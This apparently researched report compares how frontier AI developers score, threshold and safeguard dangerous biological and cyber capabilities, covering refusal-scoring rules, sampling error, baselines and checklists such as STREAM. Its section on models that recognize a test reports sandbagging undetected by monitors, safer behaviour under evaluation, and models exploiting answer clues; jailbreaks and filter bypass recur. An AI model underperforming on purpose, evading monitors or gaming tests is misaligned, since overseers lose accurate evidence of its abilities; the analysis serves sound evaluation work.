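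More recently, GPT-6 Astra was tested on SRE-Bench, which involves working out how software functions without its source code. It solved 88% of the test on the first attempt and 99.2% when the best of four attempts was counted.

Whether the average or the best of several attempts is the right score to use depends on whether an attacker could recognize a success. A hacker can see whether an exploit works and discard the failures, so the best of several attempts is a realistic measure. A would-be weapon maker may have no safe way to check a biological answer. For this reason, Anthropic treated the average as the more faithful figure for a set of creative biology questions. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on them but scored 0.81 when graders took the best of 30 answers to each question.

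Developers can make some of these differences easier to handle by reporting results at several settings. For example, OpenAI plots GPT-6 Astra's success on ExploitGym against the amount of text the model produced. Another developer could then compare its own model with GPT-6 Astra at the same amount of text, even if it stopped its runs earlier.

### Safeguards on or off

Safeguards affect capability scores as well as refusal rates. Like the later 5.2 pair, the two models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) differ only in their safeguards. The blogger paddo reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that they scored 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, though the tasks did not involve cyberattacks.

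Safeguards can even change which model answers. paddo describes an earlier episode in which users thought Claude Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside benchmarking company found that the model had not changed, but that a filter was sending the hardest tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Benchmarks run on Fable 5 at that time therefore partly measured Opus 4.8.

OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym on GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards. That is a sensible way to measure what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards, but comparing the results with a test of a competitor's public product would be misleading. SecureBio had a similar problem when it examined how often GPT-5.5 refused dangerous requests. Its figure for GPT-5.4 included the effect of safety filters, but OpenAI had switched the filters off for the GPT-5.5 tests, so SecureBio declined to draw a conclusion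 about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse in normal use.

Developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they have trained to answer even unsafe requests. The extra training reduces refusals but can change the model in other ways. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, GPT-6 Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. On a test of how well coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 to 0.42. A developer that reports scores for only one version, whichever it is, may therefore understate what its model can do.

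### When a refusal counts as a success

If a model refuses a question on a capability test, the tester can't tell whether the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore published a second score for several of the biology tests it ran on GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as successes. OpenAI calls this score a conservative upper bound on the model's performance.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers them all, while Model B refuses 30. The table shows how their scores change with the scoring rule, although their answers stay the same.

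| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 20 |
| Refusals | 0 | 30 |
| Score if refusals count as failures | 60% | 50% |
| Score if the tester excludes refusals | 60% | 71% |
| Score if refusals count as successes | 60% | 80% |

Model A looks more capable under the first rule and less capable under the other two. If the developer's level of concern were 75%, Model B would cross it only when refusals counted as successes.

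The choice determined whether GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's threshold on a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological threats. The model scored 63.33% before the adjustment and 90.00% after it, equivalent to 38 and 54 correct answers. The threshold was an expert score of 80%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's two scores were 55.78% and 63.11%. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of the model, excluded refusals, and got 57.8%. All three are honest results for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, and a competitor could compare its own model with whichever result made that model look better.

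Counting refusals as successes makes sense when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger, since users may find ways around a refusal. But it also raises the scores of models that refuse more, and a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes most of the large jumps in the adjusted scores to safety training. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* likewise treats the few big increases as likely artifacts of the adjustment. A reader comparing adjusted scores across companies could mistake frequent refusals for greater knowledge.

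Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that OpenAI's rule is a value judgment presented as a technical method. The company had to decide whether it would rather overestimate a model's ability or miss a dangerous model. Martino Lena considers the decision defensible but objects that the card doesn't identify it as a value judgment. That seems right, although OpenAI does publish both scores and explain the rule, so readers who would rather risk the other error can use the unadjusted score.

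Excluding refusals can also mislead, because if a model refuses the hardest questions, its average on the rest will overstate its ability. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, but it refused more than 90% of the questions and was scored only on the rest.

What counts as a refusal can also be unclear. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task, offered a safer alternative, and then gave information that partly solved the original problem. A tester who scored all such replies as zero would underestimate how much the model helped.

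### Models that recognize a test

A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. It might act more safely than it would with real users, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors detecting it, though the experiments pushed the model to evade the monitors.

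Models can also pick up clues about the answers. OpenAI used to give its models sets of five designed proteins and ask which would bind to a target, without telling them that only one in each set would. Some intermediate versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred this from the phrase "single_true" in the name of a setting on the test computer. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because of this flaw.

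Scores are hard to compare because two models may differ in how often they recognize a test and in what they do when they recognize it. A developer can count how often its model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, and OpenAI does something similar. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so a low count could mean that the model rarely noticed it was being tested or that it rarely said so.

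### Sampling error

Even if two developers matched all these conditions, chance would still affect their scores. A benchmark contains a limited selection of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different result. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* questions right, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

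For Anthropic's 33-question weapons test, with scores near 50%, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/33), or about 17 percentage points either way. For the difference between two independent scores, the margin is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂),

which comes to about 24 points for two scores near 50% on 33 questions each. Claude Opus 4's score of 17 and Claude Sonnet 3.7's score of 18 differ by only 3 points, so they give no useful evidence about which model knew more. The test could still answer a cruder question. Anthropic had set its level of concern at 27 out of 33, or 82%, and 17 out of 33 is well below that even after adding 17 points.

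The 24-point margin is calculated as if the two scores came from separate sets of questions. If both models answer the same questions, testers can compare them question by question, which usually gives a smaller margin. If the two Claude models had differed on only five questions, with one ahead on three and the other on two, the margin would be roughly 13 points. Outsiders can make this calculation only if the developers publish results for each question, or at least say how often the models differed.

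Larger tests narrow the margin of error, but slowly. On the 322-question virology test, the margin for the difference between o3's 44% and o1's 35% is about 7.5 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the 9-point gap. Detecting a 5-point difference between two models near 50% would require about 770 questions under the same assumptions.

Running the same questions many times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck of which questions are on the test. SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0% ± 0.3% after at least ten runs. The formula gives a margin of up to 5.5 points once the choice of questions is included, so the 0.3 seems to cover only the variation between runs. OpenAI warned in its o3 card that, for this reason, its own method could produce confidence intervals that are too narrow on small tests. Two developers could therefore both publish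 a "95% confidence interval" when only one of them has included the variation from the choice of questions.

### What a reusable score needs

For someone else to reuse a score, the report must identify the exact test and model, describe how the developer ran and marked the test, and give enough of the results to recalculate the score under another rule. This needn't take much space. An adequate statement for a virology test might read as follows (the model and its results are invented):

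> We tested the model released on 3 March, with its refusal training in place and its biology filters off. We gave it all 322 questions of the multiple-answer Virology Capabilities Test, including those with images, using the standard prompt, high reasoning effort, no worked examples and no tools. We ran the test ten times and averaged the results, without selecting the best answers. On average, the model got 161 questions right and 129 wrong, and refused 32. The 95% margin of error, which accounts for the choice of questions, is 5.5 percentage points. SecureBio's experts averaged 22.1% on the same version.

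Another developer could repeat this test, and a reader could calculate the score under any of the three rules for refusals. If a test has open-ended answers, the report should also say who or what graded them and how well that grader agreed with a second grader. If the model works as an agent, the report should name the harness and state the limits on time and text. If the developer adjusted its prompts during testing, the International Network recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The developer should also disclose any sign that the model had seen the answers or recognized the test.

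Some of this information may be commercially valuable or useful to attackers. Reed and colleagues examined three cards from 2025, and none described elicitation in full. They suggest that companies give the details they can't publish to an independent third party, which could publicly confirm that the company followed good practice.

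## Do developers mean the same thing by a threshold and a safeguard?

Two developers could run the same test in the same way, get the same score, and still draw different conclusions. Each sets its own capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Each also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

### Four companies' biological thresholds

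The table below compares the biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. The other companies' definitions come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Meta's comparison point comes from *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all four companies belong.

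| Threshold | Whom the model helps | Harm | Compared with | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | They make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploy it | No date in the definition | Filters, access controls and security at least as strong as Anthropic's current "ASL-3" protections |
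| Anthropic, new weapons (CB-2) | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | A new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | The same strength of protection over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | They create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
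| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | A highly dangerous new threat, or unaided production of a regulated or new one | No date in the definition | Safeguards during development, whatever the release plans |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | Measures against misuse and theft of the model |
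| Meta, outcome 1 | Actors with low or moderate skill | Known weapons of medium impact | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Depends on the risk level; Meta stops development if it can't reduce a "critical" risk |
| Meta, outcomes 2 and 3 | Highly skilled actors | High-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents or new | As above | As above |

The Google DeepMind and Meta rows show the wording of December 2025. OpenAI's definitions are older and come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming, but OpenAI was still using the version 2 thresholds when it assessed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

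OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "CB-1" thresholds both describe a model that helps someone with modest training produce a known kind of weapon. But Anthropic's definition also includes deploying the weapon, and the weapon must be capable of catastrophic damage. A model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but not spread it might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

The upper thresholds differ more. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by operating laboratory equipment and producing a regulated agent with no human help, even if the agent is already known. Anthropic's CB-2 covers only new weapons, so the same model might get no further than CB-1. Anthropic also describes the people involved much more specifically, while OpenAI refers only to an expert. Anthropic assumes a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programs, and the model has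 to replace a specialist whose expertise is shared by perhaps a few hundred people in the world.

Developers can use the same word for different thresholds, which can mislead readers more than different words would. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", but the one in the table is closer to OpenAI's "High" threshold than to its "Critical" one. Microsoft also has a "High" level, but a model can reach it either by helping someone with a science education make a known weapon or by helping an expert make a new one. Microsoft's and Google DeepMind's levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's current thresholds don't cover.

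Two companies could even share a definition and apply it differently. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was High in biology, each with a bar based on expert performance. The model cleared three, one only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes. On the fourth, an open-ended test of fixing laboratory protocols, it scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as successes, against a bar of 54%. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, and it noted that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. For the Critical level, OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set provisional bars for three new tests, and the model cleared none.

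Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance in 2024. It now makes an overall argument about whether a model has reached a threshold, and accepts that it can't yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide this. A reader can check OpenAI's scores against its cutoffs, but has to judge Anthropic's argument as a whole. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely more on numbers than most developers do, according to METR.

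### Dangerous ability and acceptable release

The Frontier Model Forum separates two kinds of threshold that developers apply in sequence. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold sets how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. The Forum applies the same idea to further training. A developer can still release a model that crosses the enabling threshold, but must first show that it meets the deployment threshold.

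GPT-6 Astra crossed two of OpenAI's enabling thresholds, High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. So "Critical" described the model's capabilities, and the release decision depended on a separate judgment about what users could do with the safeguards in place.

Meta rates a model's risk as moderate, high or critical for the planned type of release, which might be closed, limited or fully open. The same model could therefore have a lower rating as a closed service than as a free download, while OpenAI's capability rating would be the same in both cases. Equating Meta's "high" with OpenAI's "High" would confuse remaining risk with capability.

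Deployment thresholds are harder to compare because developers define them loosely. According to the Forum's survey, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" the risks. Amazon gives the example of preventing malicious actors from reliably drawing out the dangerous ability. None of these phrases specifies how much risk is acceptable, although the EU's code of practice now calls for explicit risk-acceptance criteria from signatories.

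### Dangerous compared with what?

A threshold defined by how much a model helps an attacker needs a baseline, meaning the help an attacker could get without the model. The Forum distinguishes a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, from a marginal one, which is whatever is available when the developer assesses the model.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the baseline the developer chooses. Suppose a small group of novices would have a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, a 5% chance with the best AI models already on the market, and a 6% chance with a new model. If the developer's threshold is any increase above 2 percentage points, the new model crosses it when compared with the 2021 tools, but not when compared with the existing models.

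| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Chance with it | Increase | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, tools of 2021 | 1% | 6% | 5 points | Yes |
| Marginal, today's tools | 5% | 6% | 1 point | No |

The numbers are invented, but a developer could honestly give either answer. The fixed baseline shows that novices have become much more dangerous since 2021, and the marginal one shows that this release would add little to that danger.

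Marginal baselines allow what the Forum calls "risk creep". If the starting chance is *r* and each new model may add up to *d*, then after *n* releases the chance can reach

*r* + *nd*

without any model crossing the threshold. Ten successive models that each added one point would take the novices from 5% to 15%, and every developer would have passed its own test. A careless company can also lower the bar for everyone, since its model becomes part of the next company's baseline.

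A fixed baseline catches the accumulated risk, but the Forum points out that a company that keeps to one may hold itself back while competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The label also becomes less informative once most models are past the threshold. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all High in biology, so a buyer can't tell from the rating which of the three is most capable.

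Developers also use different fixed baselines. OpenAI uses 2021 for its High threshold, Anthropic offers 2023 as an example for new weapons, and Google DeepMind uses a hypothetical world without generative AI. Suppose the novices had a 1% chance in 2021 and a 2% chance with the best models of 2023, and a new model would give them a 3.5% chance. The increase would be 2.5 points over the 2021 baseline and 1.5 over the 2023 one, so under the same two-point rule, only a company using the 2021 baseline would report that the model had crossed the threshold.

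Most companies' policies include a marginal element, which takes into account existing tools or other developers' actions. Meta looks for "net new" outcomes, which nobody could achieve with existing tools. Microsoft and Amazon also compare a model with what is already available. OpenAI judges capability against its fixed baseline, but may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google's 2025 framework made adoption of some of its protocols depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

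Such clauses mean that developers themselves need to compare safety practices. Anthropic is the most explicit about this. If it justifies a release partly by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, its risk report has to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. When that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to match competitors' safety measures in certain circumstances, but it expects that it often won't have enough information to know whether those circumstances apply. If a leading developer can't reliably tell how careful its rivals are, a hospital choosing between their products probably can't either.

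### What twelve frameworks have in common

The frameworks look much more alike when compared by their headings. METR checked policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA for nine elements. All twelve cover deployment safeguards, accountability and policy updates. Eleven cover protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. Nine have capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full ability in tests, even though a threshold is of little use if the tests underestimate the model.

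A count like this helps readers find gaps, such as the three companies without capability thresholds. It can't show whether one company's condition for halting is stricter than another's, and METR itself cautions that some of the policies differ substantially.

The count is also out of date because METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, under which each threshold came with required safeguards meant to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. To guard against new biological weapons, it recommends defenses that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, while Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as today's to more uses. GovAI's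 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, lists keeping at least the ASL-3 protections among the commitments that don't depend on competitors.

Anthropic's promises to pause have changed too. It now commits to delaying development or deployment over inadequate safety only when its models are highly capable and either it has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. A table that marked "conditions for halting development" as present in both the old and new policies would not show how those conditions changed.

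Anthropic also changed the threshold itself. In version 2.2, the upper level concerned substantial help to the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Anthropic revised it in May to track the threat more closely, and by version 3.4 it concerned replacing scarce specialists.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's and the EU's requirements. OpenAI described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both its definitions and its practice.

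### Four kinds of safeguard

Developers use "safeguard" for measures that work in very different ways. Refusal training, for example, changes the model so that it declines dangerous requests. The model keeps this behavior wherever it is deployed, but a cleverly written prompt, or jailbreak, can sometimes get around it, and anyone who has the weights can try to train it away.

Filters are programs separate from the model that check what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to spot conversations about biology or cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model to decide whether to block a reply. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns inside the model that suggest it is about to produce harmful output. It trains refusals and filters separately, so that an attack on one is less likely to defeat the other. Filters normally run on the developer's servers, so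 they offer no protection once someone else has the model's weights.

Access limits restrict who can use an ability. For example, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for working demonstrations of software attacks under its ordinary settings, and 92% under the settings for approved security professionals. The strength of this kind of safeguard depends on how well users are vetted.

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data to try to stop the model from acquiring a dangerous ability. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material on cyberattacks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The approach suits a company that publishes its weights, as Moonshot does, because it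 doesn't depend on controlling each copy. But a model may still work out much of what it would have learned from the removed documents, and defenders lose some useful help along with attackers.

The type of safeguard affects a model's capability rating as well as its risk. Removing dangerous material from the training data lowers a model's score on a dangerous-capability test and could keep it below a threshold. A company that relied on filters instead would usually test the model with the filters off, report that it had crossed the threshold, and then describe its protections. Its report would look more alarming than one from a company that removed the data, even if customers could do less harm with the filtered model.

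Some developers also count a model's alignment with their intentions as a safeguard. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever to prevent potential misaligned behavior". This applies only to a model acting outside its instructions, for example by breaking into a computer nobody asked it to attack. OpenAI also uses a monitoring system that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause its work, but warns that harm may occur before the system steps in.

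OpenAI combines refusals, blocked replies and account bans to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. It reasons that a novice would need repeated, tailored advice over many steps, so one dangerous answer matters less than a steady supply of them. The card therefore does not present alignment as OpenAI's main protection against bioterrorism.

### Measuring whether safeguards work

Safeguards are hard to compare by how often they stop dangerous requests, because that figure depends heavily on which requests are used, even for one company's models. The table gives three biology results from the GPT-6 Astra card.

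| Test | Protection in place | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's set of severe requests | The model's own training | 94.3% handled safely | 99.8% handled safely |
| OpenAI's set of severe jailbreaks | The model's own training | 10.3% refused | 98.2% refused |
| SecureBio's BioTIER | A version with safeguards | 66.2% refused | 82.9% refused |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks either very safe or barely protected, depending on which row of the results you read. OpenAI had attacker models write the jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models, so a low score for Sol was expected. GPT-6 Astra's higher score is still evidence of better protection, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training. But if a competitor published a 95% refusal rate on ordinary dangerous requests, that figure couldn't be compared with Astra's 98.2% on jailbreaks.

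SecureBio's lower figures may reflect harder requests or a different view of which requests a model should refuse. SecureBio also counts a reply as a refusal if a jury of models judges that it doesn't substantively answer the question. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the replies not counted as refusals varied in how dangerous they were, which can't be seen from a single percentage.

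Refusal rates need to be reported with the share of harmless requests a model allows, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. On BioTIER, GPT-6 Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many legitimate biologists use the product and how much a refusal hinders them.

How well a model resists a persistent attacker also matters more than how well it resists a single request. As with repeated attempts at a capability test, the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. A model that resists 98.2% of attacks would have only about a 40% chance of resisting 50 independent ones. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a developer can close the account. OpenAI addresses part of this with a test in which the attacker adapts over several turns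 and the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt.

OpenAI also reports how much effort it put into looking for jailbreaks. One part of its automated search used computing equivalent to an estimated 200,000 hours on an A100 chip, and four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. These figures suggest that OpenAI searched hard, but they don't show how long a skilled attacker with a new idea would need. A company with more efficient search methods could also do equally good work in fewer hours.

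Anthropic's policy sets goals relative to the company's own benchmarks. Anthropic commits to keeping its filters at least as robust as the first version of its "Constitutional Classifiers". Its plans for models that can automate research include making its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people to report them. Meta judges the risk remaining in its planned release, and Moonshot reports a drop in a hacking score. These companies all use different measures, so the measures don't support a like-for-like comparison of safeguards.

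### Should developers agree on definitions?

One reason to let definitions vary is that products differ. A company that publishes its models' weights can't rely on filters or account bans. For a company that sells specialized tools to businesses, discriminatory decisions may be a bigger risk than pandemics, and Cohere's and NVIDIA's policies give more attention than most to risks in particular fields.

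The science is also immature. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set rules for how much computing to use in drawing out a model's abilities and how large a safety margin to leave below a threshold. Anthropic dropped both rules in 2024 because it found that such specifics go out of date. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since the February 2026 rewrite and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the whole industry had adopted the 2023 rules, every company might now be working around the same mistakes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* likewise describes full safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) as an aspiration, because it is difficult to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of ability brings new complications.

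Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility allows one company's idea of a good risk assessment to be very different from another's. It would prefer that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate and that countries harmonize the standards of evidence. The Frontier Model Forum also thinks that a common industry practice would help with the choice of baseline. Another reason to agree on thresholds is that a company that writes its own can rewrite it as its models approach it. The new definition may well be better, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is or whether it's only more convenient for the company.

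The science is immature, which is a good reason not to standardize tests or safeguards, but a much weaker reason for each company to choose its own attacker, size of harm and comparison date. Those choices are conventions, and no experiment will settle whether 2021 or 2023 is the correct baseline. Companies could adopt common conventions for reporting and keep their own thresholds for decisions. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic could each report how much their latest model helps a person with an undergraduate science degree produce a known pathogen, compared with the tools of 2021 and with those available today.

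A reliable answer would often be expensive to get. The most direct method is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. Such trials are slow when run in real laboratories, so many of the answers would have to be expert judgments with wide margins of error. Even so, readers would learn more about the models' relative danger from two rough estimates of the same quantity than from the labels "High" and "CB-1".

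## What do reporting checklists fix?

Each company can describe its own tests more fully without anyone's consent, but it would have to negotiate with rivals to set common thresholds. Several groups of researchers have written checklists of what such a description should include. One of them, STREAM, covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) presented it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* as a first version that they expected to revise.

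### How STREAM works

The eight authors include researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford University. They took comments from 23 experts in government, nonprofits, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Examples of what the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability tested and the kind of attacker it might help |
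| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format and the grading method |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested and the safeguards that were on |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they scored |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

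Some criteria are alternatives. Three apply only to tests with human graders, for example, and another three only to tests that a model grades.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth one point. For example, the minimum for one criterion is to say whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. For full credit, the developer must also give the range of scores that would count as such evidence, briefly justify the range, and say whether it chose the range before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues offer an invented example in which science undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scored below 60% would almost certainly lack expert skill, while a higher score would only be a reason to test further.

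Point totals can be misleading. If 20 criteria apply to a test, a developer that meets the minimum on all 20 gets 10 points, and so does one that fully meets ten and ignores the rest. If the second developer didn't report which safeguards were on, readers can't safely compare its test score with a competitor's, however thorough the other details are.

STREAM allows developers to withhold details that could help an attacker. They get the same credit as if they had published the details, provided they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in the system card. The statement does little to help readers compare two companies unless the same body has seen both companies' methods and is willing to say how they differ. Developers can also censor part of a sample question. One of the paper's examples blacks out the pathogen,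 the trait and the gene, but still shows the question's structure and its difficulty relative to the rest of the test.

Only information in the system card counts. If a benchmark's original paper reports expert scores, a developer gets no credit for them unless its system card repeats them. This means people don't have to search other documents, but a company that splits its evidence among several reports, as Google does, could do badly if an assessor picks the wrong one.

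### What three system cards left out

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently scored the descriptions of most tests, but only one made the first assessment of Google's card. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They had all helped write STREAM, and they accept that other people might reasonably score some items differently.

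The tally has 23 criteria. For 16 of them, at least one test in at least one card met the minimum, and for eight of those 16, at least one test earned full credit. But no single test met the minimum on anywhere near 16 criteria.

| System card | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 that applied |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
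| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-described test, from LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-described tests | 5 of 19 |

The gap between 16 and 11 is encouraging in one way, because if one company has published a detail without apparent harm, its competitors can probably publish it too. Some of the missing facts, such as the number of questions or the scores of human experts, were already in the benchmarks' papers, and a developer could have copied them in a sentence.

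The other seven criteria are harder, because none of the cards met even the minimum. None gave a sample question from a chemical or biological benchmark. Anthropic described its private test of weapons knowledge so generally that outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a sequence of steps. A model that does well at recall may be much less useful to an attacker than one that can plan.

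The companies also failed to say what would have proved their conclusions wrong. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not which combination of results would have led it to a higher risk rating. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. By September 2026 it was publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it rated GPT-6 Astra High in biology as a precaution, which shows that such thresholds don't fully determine the rating.

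All three cards were published before STREAM, so the study can't show whether the checklist improves reporting. It probably also makes the industry's reporting look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues chose cards that were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published too little to score.

### Three more kinds of card

Other researchers have proposed formats with confusingly similar names. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an assessment. Dhar and colleagues designed EvalCards as short summaries of a model's results. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that brings together published results from many sources.

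| Format | What it describes | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks, one at a time | The developer, in its system card |
| Audit Card | Who assessed a model, with what access and under what terms | The assessors, separately or in the system card |
| EvalCard | One model's main results on a page or so | The developer |
| Evaluation Card | All the collected results for a model or a benchmark | Software that reads shared databases |

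An assessor might use sound methods but have too little time, or depend on the developer for future work, and a good description of the test wouldn't reveal either problem. In Audit Cards, Staufer and colleagues therefore recommend that reports cover who the assessors are, what they assessed and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process (including how the developer chose and paid them), and any independent review.

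Researchers scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what was assessed and 1.15 on how it was assessed, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on integrity. Only three contained any information about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even those mostly covered the people who provided human baselines. None included the conditions under which its findings would expire, such as further training of the model. Four Google documents averaged between 0.56 and 1.44 across all topics, so the company that wrote a report was a poor guide to how much information it contained.

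EvalCards are much shorter. They list the types of input and output tested, the languages, the capability and safety results, and any outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues also want each card to come with a form for challenging its claims and a named team to respond. They filled in sample cards from what developers had published. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, lists 11 capability benchmarks but has "N.A" as the metric for six of them, and its safety and outside-assessment sections contain only "N.A".

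Such blanks are useful because they are easier to notice than a subject missing from a 200-page report. But "N.A" doesn't show why a result is missing, and a better form would have a separate entry for each possible reason.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that developers have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. Their software instead takes results from Every Eval Ever, a community repository that stores scores and test settings in a machine-readable format, and combines them with descriptions of benchmarks and models. It matches different names for the same model and breaks each benchmark into its parts. For example, it identifies a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" as the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in one version of the test, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The software then flags missing settings and conflicting scores.

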